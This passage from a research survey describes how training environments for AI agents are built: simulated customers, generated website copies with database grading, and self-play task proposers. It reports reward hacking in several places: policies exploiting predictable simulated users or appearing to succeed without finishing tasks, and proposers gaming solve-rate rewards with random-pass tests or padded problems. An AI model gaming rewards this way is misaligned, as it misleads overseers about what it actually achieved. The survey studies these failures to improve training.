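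EnvSimBench is in some ways easier than Simia's simulation task, because Simia's simulator has neither the source code nor a complete record of the state and has to work out the situation from the conversation. Anyone with the source code could run it instead of simulating it. EnvSimBench is stricter in another way, because it requires the simulator to match one particular program. Simia's airline is invented, so its simulator can make up a customer's date of birth but should remember it.

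Training helps somewhat. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 6,230 recorded calls, and it predicted the state correctly 45.3% of the time, slightly more often than any of the larger models. It still failed on nearly all calls with five or six changes. When the fine-tuned model replaced the large models in EnvScaler's pipeline, 204 environments passed the quality filter instead of 191. Liu and colleagues warn that this result is partly circular because the filter's data resembles the model's training data.

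### A simulated customer and a real database

τ-bench combines the two approaches, with real code and a real database behind the tools and a language model as the customer. This simulator receives a description of the customer's goal and any constraints, such as which flights are acceptable, and writes the customer's messages one at a time. The result of the database check therefore depends partly on what the simulated customer said along the way.

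*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that builds training tasks of this kind with unusually strict checks. One agent turns a company's written rules into database constraints, so the database rejects any forbidden change. Another agent fills the database with borderline cases, such as a customer one purchase short of a limit. A third explores the environment until it finds a valid solution, and the resulting database becomes the required final state. The pipeline produced 20,000 tasks in eight domains. Training on them, first with imitation and then with reinforcement learning, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on τ²-bench from 40.7% to 79.5%.

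A simulated customer can be unrealistic even when the checks on the database are strict. If a team ran the customer model at a low temperature, which makes its output less varied, the customer would tend to react to similar messages in similar ways, so an approach that worked once would probably keep working. A policy could learn to exploit those reactions and do worse with anyone who reacts differently. This would be a form of reward hacking, even without any tampering with the checker. A team that tested the policy only with the customer used in training would see the score rise and might never notice the problem.

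### Replacing the simulated customer with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people. 451 recruited participants played the customers in 165 of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, and 31 language models played the same roles. The agent, the tasks and the database check stayed the same. Three separate groups of people completed every task, which showed how much people differ from each other.

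The comparison covers four aspects of behaviour. These are communication style, how customers share information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react when the agent makes a mistake. Each aspect combines several measurements. For a measurement with value H among people and M for a simulator, the score is

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

A simulator that matches people exactly scores 100. One that expresses uncertainty half as often as people do scores 67 on that measurement.

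Zhou and colleagues also compared how often the agent succeeded. They sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated the average difference between the agent's success rate with a simulator and with people. The overall score combines these results with a comparison of how people and simulators rated the agent afterwards. The first row compares people with other people:

| Who played the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Gap in success rate (points) | Overall |
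|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 75.3 | 71.5 | 56.3 | 11.7 | 71.1 |
| CoSER-8B | 37.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 10.9 | 67.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 14.0 | 62.0 |

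DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall score of the 31 models but still scored far below people. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar. They tended to provide all their information at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly changed course instead of objecting when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that raises agents' success rates above what they achieve with people.

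A more capable model doesn't necessarily play a customer more realistically. GPT-5.1 resembled people more than GPT-4o did overall, but it gave a more misleading estimate of the agent's success rate.

The simulators also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1's rating of how human-like the agent seemed was higher than people's by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall rating was 18% too high. Systems like Simia could have the same problem, because the model that plays the environment also sets the reward. The database check's results were largely unrelated to people's judgments of conversation quality.

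The study's participants were paid to play a role and had no order or flight of their own at stake, so real customers might be more impatient or confused. Some tasks in this version of τ-bench have known errors, although these affected both people and simulators. Zhou and colleagues measured how agents perform but did not train any, so the effect on training is an inference.

In 2026, Seshadri and colleagues also compared simulated and human customers in τ-bench's retail shop. They focused on demographic differences, which an average across all participants can hide. A simulator might represent one group of customers reasonably well and another badly, and a policy trained with it would get less practice with the second group.

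### Training a better customer

MIMESIS, from October 2026, trains its simulator on human conversations, whereas most simulators are general-purpose models instructed to act like a customer. This could help with the uniform style and excessive cooperation that Zhou and colleagues found, since both seem to come from training models to be helpful assistants.

Specialized training doesn't guarantee realism. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that developers had fine-tuned to simulate users or behave more like people, including CoSER-8B and UserLM-8B. Their overall scores ranged from 46.9 to 67.2, lower than those of most general-purpose models in the main comparison. The specialized models were small, with around 8 billion parameters in at least three cases, which may partly explain their low scores. They may also have learned from casual conversations, which reveal little about how people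 behave when returning a purchase.

Even a better checker can't make up for a badly simulated user. Suppose every simulated customer gives the order number and the reason for cancelling in the first message, then agrees to whatever the agent proposes. The policy never has to ask for missing details, so it may stop asking. The right order is still cancelled, so the checker correctly passes the rollout. The weakness appears only with real customers, such as one who has three orders and writes "I want to cancel my order" without saying which.

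## Generated copies of websites and applications

An agent in τ-bench cancels an order by calling a function. Most websites and office applications don't offer outside agents such a function, so the agent has to look at the screen, click and type, as a person would. Training these computer-use agents requires an application with working pages as well as a database, whereas the tool environments in Agent World Model have no screen.

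### Why live sites make poor training grounds

Pandya, Gupta and colleagues explain in *Echoverse* that the work most worth teaching, such as email, banking and health records, requires a login. Every attempt changes a real account, and some changes, such as sending a message, can't be undone. The site also can't be reset between attempts, so rollouts of the same task would start from different states. Only the site's owner can read its database, so a training system has to rely on a judge to decide from screenshots whether an attempt appears to have succeeded.

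Public pages are easier to train on. OpenWebRL, a 4-billion-parameter agent, was trained by reinforcement learning on 704 live sites, with a judge setting the reward. But public sites change, and many block automated visitors. In experiments in *WebHarbor* (2026), which presents a collection of rebuilt websites, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, and site changes had made 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager obsolete. Live sites can also be slower. *Weblica* (2026), which describes 2,560 generated training sites, reports that serving sites locally helped cut the wait after each action from about 1.5 seconds to between 50 and 150 milliseconds.

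### From a specification to a working application

Microsoft's Echoverse, from July 2026, consists of 12 generated environments. Ten of them each imitate a type of application, such as email, online banking or a marketplace for holiday lodgings (EchoStay). Coding agents do most of the building, under human supervision.

People write a few typical scenarios, tasks and features. The agents expand these into a specification, then into claims they can test, such as that cancelling a booking frees its dates. They then write the application, which consists of a database, a backend (the code that reads and changes the database) and a frontend (the pages a user sees). Other agents test each claim by using the pages and reading the database. When claims fail, another group of agents looks for shared causes and repairs the layer at fault. An environment passes this stage once at least 95% of its claims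 hold and no serious fault remains.

EchoStay has 23 tables and about 180,000 records, compared with an average of 129 records in Agent World Model. EchoStay's listings and reviews come from a public dataset about Airbnb.

The agents then write tasks about records that exist in the database and run a query to obtain the expected answer or change. Another agent, which may read the source code, checks that the pages allow the task. This check distinguishes impossible tasks from hard ones better than the filter in Endless Terminals, which relies on a strong model's attempts.

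### Grading from the database

Each rollout gets its own copy of the database. When the policy finishes, a program compares the copy with the original and lists every row that the rollout added, changed or deleted. If the task was to change something, the list must contain that change. If the task was to look something up, the policy's answer must match the value from the database.

A language model makes the final comparison, so the reward isn't purely programmatic. But the model receives only the goal, the expected result and the policy's answer or list of changes, not the screenshots or the policy's account of its work. Deciding whether "$288" matches $287.62 is much easier than deciding whether a fifty-step rollout succeeded.

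The model's instructions also tell it to accept extra changes, as long as the required one is present. Suppose a user asks for the Harbour Loft for two guests from 12 to 14 March. The agent picks May by mistake and confirms. It then notices, makes a second booking with the right dates and reports that the stay is booked, but never cancels the first:

| | Listing | Dates | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
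| Expected booking | Harbour Loft | 12–14 March | 2 |
| First new row | Harbour Loft | 12–14 May | 2 |
| Second new row | Harbour Loft | 12–14 March | 2 |

The rollout passes because the expected row is there, but the user pays for two stays. The list includes the May booking, but under the instructions it doesn't count against the agent.

A stricter rule would catch this. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Microsoft system whose judge checks whether the database shows the intended change "and nothing else". Taken literally, that rule would also fail an agent for a harmless extra change, such as starring an email while marking it as read.

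Neither rule catches an agent that pays without asking the user first, and τ-bench doesn't either. Awadallah and colleagues use a separate judge to reject attempts that take an irreversible step without the user's permission.

### Revising the environment along with the model

A failed rollout in Echoverse may reveal a weakness in the policy or a fault in the environment, the task or the check. The repair agents therefore examine failures before these are used to decide what the policy should practise. They may fix the software, the task's wording or the check, but they may not raise the pass rate by making a goal easier.

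In EchoStay, a faulty guest-count control stopped correct bookings from registering. Fixing it let an agent complete 78% of the affected bookings, up from 48%. In EchoChat, a messaging application, the checks no longer matched the data, and realigning them raised the share of gradable tasks from 34% to 99%.

After two rounds of such work on EchoStay, the success rate of the model trained there rose from 16.2% to 38.5%. However, Pandya and colleagues tested each version on its own set of tasks, so the rise reflects both better training and a test with fewer faults.

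### What training in Echoverse achieved

As with OpenSWE, most of the training was imitation. GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model learned from the 21,009 attempts that passed. The smaller model's average score across 14 test sets rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. Its gains on live websites were smaller, from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebVoyager and from 40.5% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web, which is unsurprising because those benchmarks mostly involve finding information on public pages.

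Reinforcement learning followed in five of the environments, on 353 tasks that the model had solved one, two or three times in four attempts. A pass or a fail says little about which of fifty clicks were useful, so a second judge looked at the screenshots and gave a point to every action that had an effect the next action built on. Each action's advantage was

advantage = (outcome reward + action reward) − mean of this sum over all actions in all rollouts of the task

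A useful click in a failed booking therefore scores higher than a click on a button that does nothing in the same rollout. The last action earns no point if the outcome is wrong, to discourage the policy from collecting points without finishing the task.

Success on 125 held-out tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%, a difference of 11 or 12 tasks. This result comes from a single run, with no comparison without the screenshot judge, so it doesn't show how much the database-based reward contributed.

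### Depth or number

Pandya and colleagues argue that the depth of environments matters more than their number. They call an environment deep if an agent can complete every workflow its tasks require, from start to finish, with effects that can be checked in the database. For example, a booking site with a broken guest count is shallow even if it has many pages.

To test this, they built shallow and deep environments for two real sites, the recipe site Allrecipes and the machine-learning site Hugging Face. They trained one model on each kind and tested both on the live sites:

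| Training | Allrecipes | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.0% | 48.0% |
| Shallow environments | 75.0% | 48.0% |
| Deep environments | 85.0% | 65.0% |

The drop on Allrecipes after shallow training amounts to one or two tasks, and the 17-point gain on Hugging Face amounts to about six of 37 tasks. The deep environments also had longer tasks, so the benefit could come from practising longer tasks rather than from the software itself.

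Another of their experiments suggests that the number of environments also matters. Increasing the training attempts from 6,400 to 20,000 in the same environments barely changed the WebVoyager score (54.8% to 55.6%) and lowered the Online-Mind2Web score (40.1% to 37.2%), while adding environments kept raising the WebVoyager score. The evidence against adding more attempts in the same environments is therefore stronger than the evidence for favoring depth over the number of environments.

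The remaining two environments each focus on one type of control. One has date pickers in 100 different frontends, and the other has search filters in 200. This variety alone was enough to improve a model trained only on these two environments from 34.0% to 57.3% on kinds of date picker it had never seen.

### Finding the faults before training starts

Echoverse's repairs rely partly on failed rollouts, whereas Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, try to remove faults before training. They had language models generate 500 websites in six fields, including shopping, banking and healthcare, and found an average of 12.4 defects per site. Only 48.6% of the tasks were possible to complete.

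One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The pages looked plausible, but the site had four faults:

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| No route to the shopping cart | Add the route and link it to the product and checkout pages |
| Price of $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on the product page | Use the database's price of $24.99 everywhere |
| "Add to cart" changes the page but not the stored cart | Connect the button to the database |
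| Success requires an order marked "placed", but no button can mark it | Add a working order button |

The last two are especially easy to miss. In one, the interface shows a change that the backend never makes. In the other, the success condition tests a field that nothing can update, so even a perfect policy would fail.

Ordinary programs handle the mechanical checks, such as whether every link leads to a page and every displayed value has a database field. Four GPT-4 agents look for other defects. One checks page structure, one checks content, one looks for contradictions between pages, and one searches for a sequence of actions that completes each task. When a defect is found, the system rechecks only what it could affect. A broken link, for example, prompts a new search for a way to complete the task. The system first fixes defects that other defects depend on, then retests the affected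 pages and tasks. Three rounds raised the share of tasks that could be completed to 90.7%, and the share on the finished sites was 94.8%.

The repaired sites still aren't complete software, because a language model proposes the database change when the policy presses a button that should save something. A program rejects the change if it alters fields that the button isn't allowed to alter or breaks the site's rules. Without this validation, the share of updates that left the database in an invalid state rose from 2.8% to 14.3%.

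### How accurate the repairs were

Zhang and colleagues compared their system with simpler methods on 80 unrepaired sites containing 1,286 defects identified by hand:

| Method | Reported defects that were real | Real defects found | Repairs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 96.1% | 39.4% | 71.8% |
| One GPT-4 reviewer | 78.4% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| Full system | 91.5% | 87.2% | 90.8% |

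A repair counted as working if it removed the defect without creating another critical one. The full system still missed about one defect in eight.

The 94.8% figure could be too high, because the check that produced it also guided the repairs. A separately written program found 92.9% of tasks possible on a held-out sample, and the team's replay of 240 tasks gave 91.7%, so any overestimate is small.

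### Training with and without the repairs

The policy in these experiments was tiny, with under 10 million parameters, and it chose from a list of available actions instead of reading the screen. The team trained it with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each result with a prediction by a second network. Impossible tasks only waste compute under GRPO, but they can harm training under PPO, because PPO discourages even sensible actions when the policy fails at a task where the second network predicted success.

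Tests on three outside benchmarks gave these success rates:

| Training | WebArena (subset) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward for success only | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, with credit for progress | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The repairs improved results on WebShop and MiniWoB++, but the 2.3-point gain on WebArena could be due to chance. Giving credit for progress, measured by database conditions such as whether the correct mouse was in the cart, added nearly as much as the repairs on two of the benchmarks and more than the repairs did on WebArena.

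Leaving out the search for impossible tasks lowered the policy's success rate on new generated sites from 58.7% to 38.5%. When the team put individual defects back into repaired sites, bad content such as placeholder text did modest harm, though it was the most common type of defect in the original sites. Faults that made tasks impossible, such as missing submit buttons, were rarer but did the most harm. Both types might do less harm to a much larger model that can already use websites.

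### From the copy back to the original

Generated sites needn't match any real one, but some pipelines copy a particular site so that the policy can practise for the original. Awadallah and colleagues did this for four sites. People recorded themselves using each site, a coding agent built a copy from the recordings, and reviewers sent it back for corrections, typically three to five times. GPT-5.4 then completed tasks on the copies, and a 9-billion-parameter model learned from its successful attempts. The results on the live sites were:

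| Training | Allrecipes | Apple | Hugging Face | GitHub | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sites only | 87.5% | 68.8% | 59.5% | 75.6% | 73.4% |
| Unrelated sites and the copies | 92.5% | 81.3% | 73.0% | 85.4% | 83.4% |

Skills from the copies carried over despite differences in layout, adverts and loading times. The second model also had more training data, so some of the ten points may reflect extra practice with websites in general.

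*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes a pipeline that copies websites from screenshots for about $3.60 each. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 97 of these copies raised its score on Online-Mind2Web from 13.2% to 20.5%. In a small human review, however, only 76% of the generated checkers gave correct verdicts. The main cause of errors was that resetting a site could fill its database with different random data, which no longer matched the stored answers.

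A copy can also look right without working properly. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt sites automatically for an average of $2.63 each in recorded model costs. On five sites that WebHarbor had also copied, its copies looked more like the originals than WebHarbor's did, but they passed 63.3% of the functional tests, compared with 76.7% for WebHarbor's. People had reviewed each WebHarbor copy in two or three rounds of an hour or two each.

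*WebHarbor* also compares training on copies with training on live sites. Starting from the same model as OpenWebRL and using the same method, its team trained on copies of 123 sites, none of them in WebVoyager:

| Training | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.2% | 47.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on copies | 81.2% | 70.4% |

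The first two rows come from OpenWebRL's own report, and the live sites may have changed since. Still, the copies seem to have been at least as useful as the real web. They were also easier, with four agents scoring 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on WebHarbor's versions of the WebVoyager sites than on the originals. The agents' ranking stayed the same, but a success rate measured on a copy is a poor predictor of the rate on the real site.

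To match OpenWebRL, the team used a judge to assign rewards, even though the team had access to the copies' databases. On 306 WebHarbor test tasks, training raised the pass rate from 35.5% to 41.5% when graded by a different judge from the one used in training, but only from 29.1% to 30.0% when graded by scripted checkers. The checkers may have rejected valid solutions, or the policy may have become better at appearing to succeed without completing the tasks.

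## Self-play in which a model sets and checks its own tasks

Most of these pipelines finish building their tasks before training starts, so the tasks can become too easy for the policy. In self-play, a model keeps writing new tasks as the policy improves. The idea comes from board games, where AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It was given only the rules, which also determined who won.

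In self-play with language models, a proposer usually writes a task and a solver, which is the policy, attempts it several times. One model can play both roles. A checker usually sets the solver's reward, though some systems use a judge to extend self-play to open-ended writing. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

A proposer that was rewarded more whenever the solver failed could write impossible tasks. Developers therefore give no reward for a task that the solver never solves, but the proposer can still be rewarded for tasks whose outcome depends on luck. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, describe an extreme case, where a proposer that controls the tests writes one that passes at random, whatever the solver submits. The proposer can then produce any solve rate,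 and the solver learns nothing.

A badly worded task can have the same effect by accident. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and the checker accepts only one, a solver that picks between them at random succeeds half the time, as it might on a sound task of medium difficulty. The solve rate can't distinguish these cases, so the system needs another way to establish what counts as a correct answer.

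### Paying the proposer for difficulty

Let p be the solve rate. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the proposer earns 1 − p, or nothing if the solver always fails or always succeeds. Wei and colleagues adapted this rule for Self-play SWE-RL, which trains a model to plant and fix bugs. Their proposer earns 1 − 1.8p, loses 0.8 if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and loses 1 if the bug is invalid. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, use

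difficulty reward = 1 − |2p − 1|

The three rules favour different tasks:

| Solve rate | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL | Explorer-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.62 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |

Explorer-Zero gives the highest reward for tasks with a 50% solve rate, where a group of rollouts is most likely to contain both successes and failures. The other two give the highest reward for tasks that the solver rarely solves. Zhao and colleagues' rule gives a reward of 0.9 for a task with a 10% solve rate and only 0.5 for one with a 50% solve rate, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

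In practice, a proposer can't aim for very low solve rates, because a few attempts can't reliably distinguish them from zero. With eight attempts per bug, the expected reward in Self-play SWE-RL is 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)^8, where p is now the solver's true chance of success. The expected reward is highest when p is about 1/4.

The difficulty reward may not matter much. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the proposer only for producing valid bugs, the solver did almost as well. They suspect that a single noisy number is too little for the proposer to learn what makes a bug hard.

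### An interpreter computes the answer

Each task in Absolute Zero involves a short Python program, an input and an output. The proposer writes the program and the input, and the Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. For example, the program might remove duplicates from a list and sort what remains, turning 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from several examples and a short description. When the solver has to find an input, the checker runs the program on its answer and accepts any input that produces the required output.

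The filter keeps programs that run without errors, avoid packages that could damage the system and give the same output when run twice. Training started from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

Self-play raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 curated maths problems, averaged 48.6. Most of the gain was in maths, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training task was about code.

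The interpreter makes the stored outputs reliable, but nothing checks the descriptions in the program-writing tasks, so a wrong description could mislead the solver. The subject matter is also narrow. Wei and colleagues compare the model to a person who can interact only with a Python interpreter. That person might master Python but would never learn what real codebases contain.

### A model writes the task and its tests together

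Running a program doesn't show whether an agent booked the right flight, so in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the checker as well as the task. The model first tries out the environment's tools. It then writes an instruction, a checker, a reference solution and three failing cases, such as wrong answers or actions that don't fulfil the request. A filter keeps the task only if the checker passes the reference solution and rejects all three failing cases.

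Llama-3.1-8B wrote 800 such tasks and learned from its own successful attempts at them. Its average success rate across four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%, while PAE, an earlier method that lacks these tests of task quality, reached only 12.9%. Success rose from 16.2% to 44.9% in web browsing, but only from 8.9% to 13.0% in τ-bench's retail environment and from 2.5% to 4.2% in its airline environment.

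The advantage over PAE shrank to 2.1 percentage points (32.2% against PAE's 30.1%) when the model imitated attempts by the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Zhou and colleagues kept the failed attempts in that experiment, so the checkers had no effect on which attempts the model imitated.

Because one model writes all the parts, the same misunderstanding can still affect all of them. Zhou and colleagues don't train the proposer, so it has no reward to exploit, but it also doesn't learn to adjust its tasks as the solver improves.

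### Working code defines the repair

Self-play SWE-RL relies on working software. Like SWE-smith, it inserts bugs into real repositories, but the model that inserts them also trains on fixing them. The model starts with a container with the code and its dependencies, and has to work out how to run the tests.

The proposer submits one patch that adds the bug and another that removes or loosens the tests that would expose it. It also supplies scripts that run the tests and read their results. In the calendar program, it might break the handling of leap years and delete the test for 29 February. The solver sees the deleted test instead of a written issue, and has to make it pass without breaking the others. The system restores the original test files before scoring, so the solver can't pass by editing them.

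The filter requires the tests to pass on the original code and some of them to fail once the bug is in place. The second patch must then hide some of those failures. The filter also restores each altered file on its own, and rejects the task if restoring any one of them fixes no failing test, because that file wasn't part of the bug. Failed repairs can become new bugs for the solver. These bugs look more like a developer's mistakes than deleted code does.

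Training a 32-billion-parameter model this way raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The self-play model consistently scored higher than a version trained in the same containers on human-curated issues and tests, even though both benchmarks use written issues, which were absent from its self-play training.

The proposer still needed careful instructions. When Wei and colleagues asked it only to add bugs, it made trivial changes such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to delete substantial blocks of code worked better, and combining this with reversals of past changes to the repository worked best.

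### A proof replaces the tests

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces tests with formal verification, which covers every permitted input. The proposer writes a specification of the permitted inputs and the conditions the output must satisfy. The solver writes a program in Rust, along with any proof steps it needs, and a tool called Verus checks them.

The filter removes duplicates and invalid specifications. To control difficulty, the pipeline labels existing tasks as easy, medium, hard or impossible by solve rate. It then prompts the proposer, whose weights never change, with some examples and a chosen difficulty level for the new task.

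The paper's headline result is a 9.6-fold improvement on a verified version of MBPP. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 36.8% of problems in one attempt after self-play and 3.8% after training without new tasks. However, both versions had trained on the benchmark's own specifications, and the one trained without new tasks did worse than a baseline that used only prompting, which scored 6.5%. Training on a separate collection gives a fairer comparison, in which self-play scored 25.3% and training without new tasks scored 11.0%.

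Verus never accepts a program that violates its specification, but it may reject a correct program if it can't prove that the program meets the specification. GRPO would penalize the solver for those false rejections, so Wilf and colleagues fine-tune only on accepted programs. The specification can still be wrong or incomplete. If a sorting task requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

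### The proposer does the task first

A proposer working with several apps may lack information about what they contain or which tasks are possible. Explorer-Zero, from October 2026, has the proposer carry out a task before writing the task's final description. The main test was AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as Spotify, Gmail and Amazon.

The proposer explores the environment, states a possible task and tries to complete it. It then submits a final task description, and the system saves the state of the environment. In one run, the proposer emptied an Amazon cart, created a reminder in the to-do app Todoist, and described the two actions as one task.

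The system then resets the environment and gives the solver only the description. The solver gets full reward if the final state it reaches matches the saved one. The comparison covers changes since the start, and in AppWorld it includes only apps that the proposer changed and that the description mentions. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, interchangeable objects count as the same, so the solver can use any apple when the task involves one.

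The proposer can also save intermediate checkpoints. A solver that fails the task earns credit for the share of checkpoints it reached, so a group of rollouts can still provide a learning signal when all of them fail.

The filter rejects tasks that lack a final description or repeat checkpoints, and those whose descriptions name an app or object missing from the proposer's own run. The proposer and solver train in turns. To score a proposal, the system runs eight solver attempts, calculates the difficulty reward, and adds 0.3 for each checkpoint and 0.3 for each app used.

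Those bonuses can outweigh the difficulty reward. A task that the solver never solves gets a reward of 1.5 if it has three checkpoints and uses two apps, while a task with the ideal 50% solve rate, one app and no checkpoints gets 1.3. The proposer can therefore get a high reward for tasks that are too hard for the solver, though it must have reached the final state itself.

### Results with and without human-written tasks

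Liu and colleagues compared Explorer-Zero with Self-Challenging and with R-Zero, which trains a proposer but takes the most common result among the solver's attempts as correct. They used a 4-billion-parameter model for ALFWorld and for ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments, and a 30-billion-parameter model for AppWorld:

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
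| None | 17.14% | 7.03% | 25.15% |
| R-Zero | 24.28% | 24.76% | 47.32% |
| Self-Challenging | 66.40% | 35.69% | 51.93% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.07% | 42.92% | 59.67% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.71% | 49.63% | 62.65% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.57% | 63.26% | 69.20% |

On AppWorld, Explorer-Zero beat Self-Challenging by 7.74 points and came within three points of a model trained on human-written tasks. These scores come from the benchmarks' own checks, so the gains can't come only from learning to match the proposer's saved states. A model trained both ways did best, but it also trained for longer.

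A simpler proposer, which wrote tasks without exploring and used the most common final state as the check, reached 29.46% on AppWorld. Letting it explore and using the state it reached as the check raised this to 45.83%, and adding checkpoints accounted for the rest of the gain. The first gain came from changing both the tasks and the check, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Explorer-Zero still depends on human work. People built AppWorld, reportedly spending five months on the data. The prompts also steer the proposer towards certain kinds of task. For instance, the AppWorld prompt recommends tasks that span two apps.

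### What a reached state proves

A saved state proves that the environment allows that outcome. This rules out blocked tasks like those in Agent World Model, but it doesn't prove that the task description specifies that outcome and no other.

In the Amazon task, for example, the proposer had put its reminder in Todoist's Inbox project, but the final description didn't mention a project. Todoist requires one, so the solver has to choose. A solver that picked another project would do what the description asked and probably still fail the match. If the solver chose the Inbox half the time, the proposer would earn the maximum difficulty reward, and training would then teach the solver to guess the proposer's habits.

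The proposer can also make a mistake and save the result. In a Spotify run, it declared a checkpoint for creating a playlist and adding suitable songs, but the saved playlist was empty because it hadn't added the songs yet. A similar mistake in the final state would cause the checker to reject a solver that followed the description correctly. The filter wouldn't detect the mistake, because it only looks for the names of apps and objects.

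The checker can also accept incorrect solutions. It ignores apps that the description doesn't mention, so a solver could delete emails while editing a playlist and still pass. Liu and colleagues don't report how often any of these errors occur. The method also needs an environment that can be reset and whose state can be recorded, which excludes most live websites.

### An open implementation with written checkers

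Unlike a comparison with a saved state, a written checker can accept more than one outcome. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) describes an open environment that uses written checkers. In one task, a customer asks a spa for a Swedish massage with any available therapist. The checker checks for a booking with the right customer and service, so the model can book any suitable therapist.

A proposer model, GLM-5.1, writes a database, tools, an instruction, a checker and a reference solution. The checker must fail on the initial database and pass after the reference solution runs. The proposer then makes the task harder in four steps, for example by adding records, budget limits or spelling mistakes. At each step, GPT-5-mini attempts the task 20 times, and its solve rate must fall within a target range, from 80–100% for the easiest level to 0–20% for the hardest. This produced 4,504 tasks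 in 1,040 domains.

These tests still let ambiguous tasks through. In a harder version of the spa task, a customer asks for a gentle massage, "nothing too hard on the pressure". GLM-5.1 succeeds 66% of the time, and nearly all its failures come from booking a massage that the database lists as medium pressure. Prime Intellect attributes these failures to the model relying on general knowledge instead of the database. But medium pressure is arguably "nothing too hard". If so, the checker rejects a reasonable choice, and the solve rate makes an ambiguous task look suitably difficult.

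The proposer doesn't yet train alongside the solver. In an early experiment, reinforcement learning on the tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average reward from 30% to about 70%, but Prime Intellect reports no outside benchmark results for that run. A second model, trained to imitate 4,417 of GLM-5.1's attempts, did improve on an outside benchmark, BFCLv3, from 18.9% to 52.3%. Prime Intellect hadn't filtered those attempts, so the result is weak evidence of how well the checkers work.

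The tasks are already easy for stronger models. GLM-5.1 succeeds in 79% of attempts at the hardest level, compared with 25% for GPT-5-mini. Prime Intellect plans to build new tasks from the hardest ones and calibrate them with a stronger solver.

### Whether the gains level off

Many published self-play runs are short, although self-play could in theory continue indefinitely. Wei and colleagues' model was still improving when training ended after 150 steps. In Absolute Zero, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving after 200 steps on tasks like those in training, while the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off.

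Wei and colleagues expect progress to stop eventually if the proposer becomes skilled enough. It could settle on one type of task and adjust a single feature to keep the solve rate at a level that earns it high rewards. With long multiplication, for example, it could keep adding digits. The solver would never master the task and would learn nothing else. Wei and colleagues recommend keeping the proposer close to its original instructions and basing its tasks on a wide range of real code.

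Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tested a much longer run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in the language Lean. The proposer wrote easier problems related to the ones the solver hadn't yet proved. A program checks every Lean proof, so wrong verdicts couldn't explain any levelling off.

The proposer still learned to game its reward. When the reward depended only on the solve rate, more than 80% of the proposer's problems eventually had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the target problems. The conclusions also became nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove more of these problems than before, but they didn't help it prove more of the target problems.

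Bailey and colleagues countered this with a judge that scored each problem for relevance and clarity. The judge affected only the proposer's reward, while Lean still decided whether a proof was correct. With the judge, the problems stayed similar in form to the targets. The estimated ceiling on the share of targets solved rose from 65.5% to 67.1%, a small gain given that the estimate varied by about 1.1 points.

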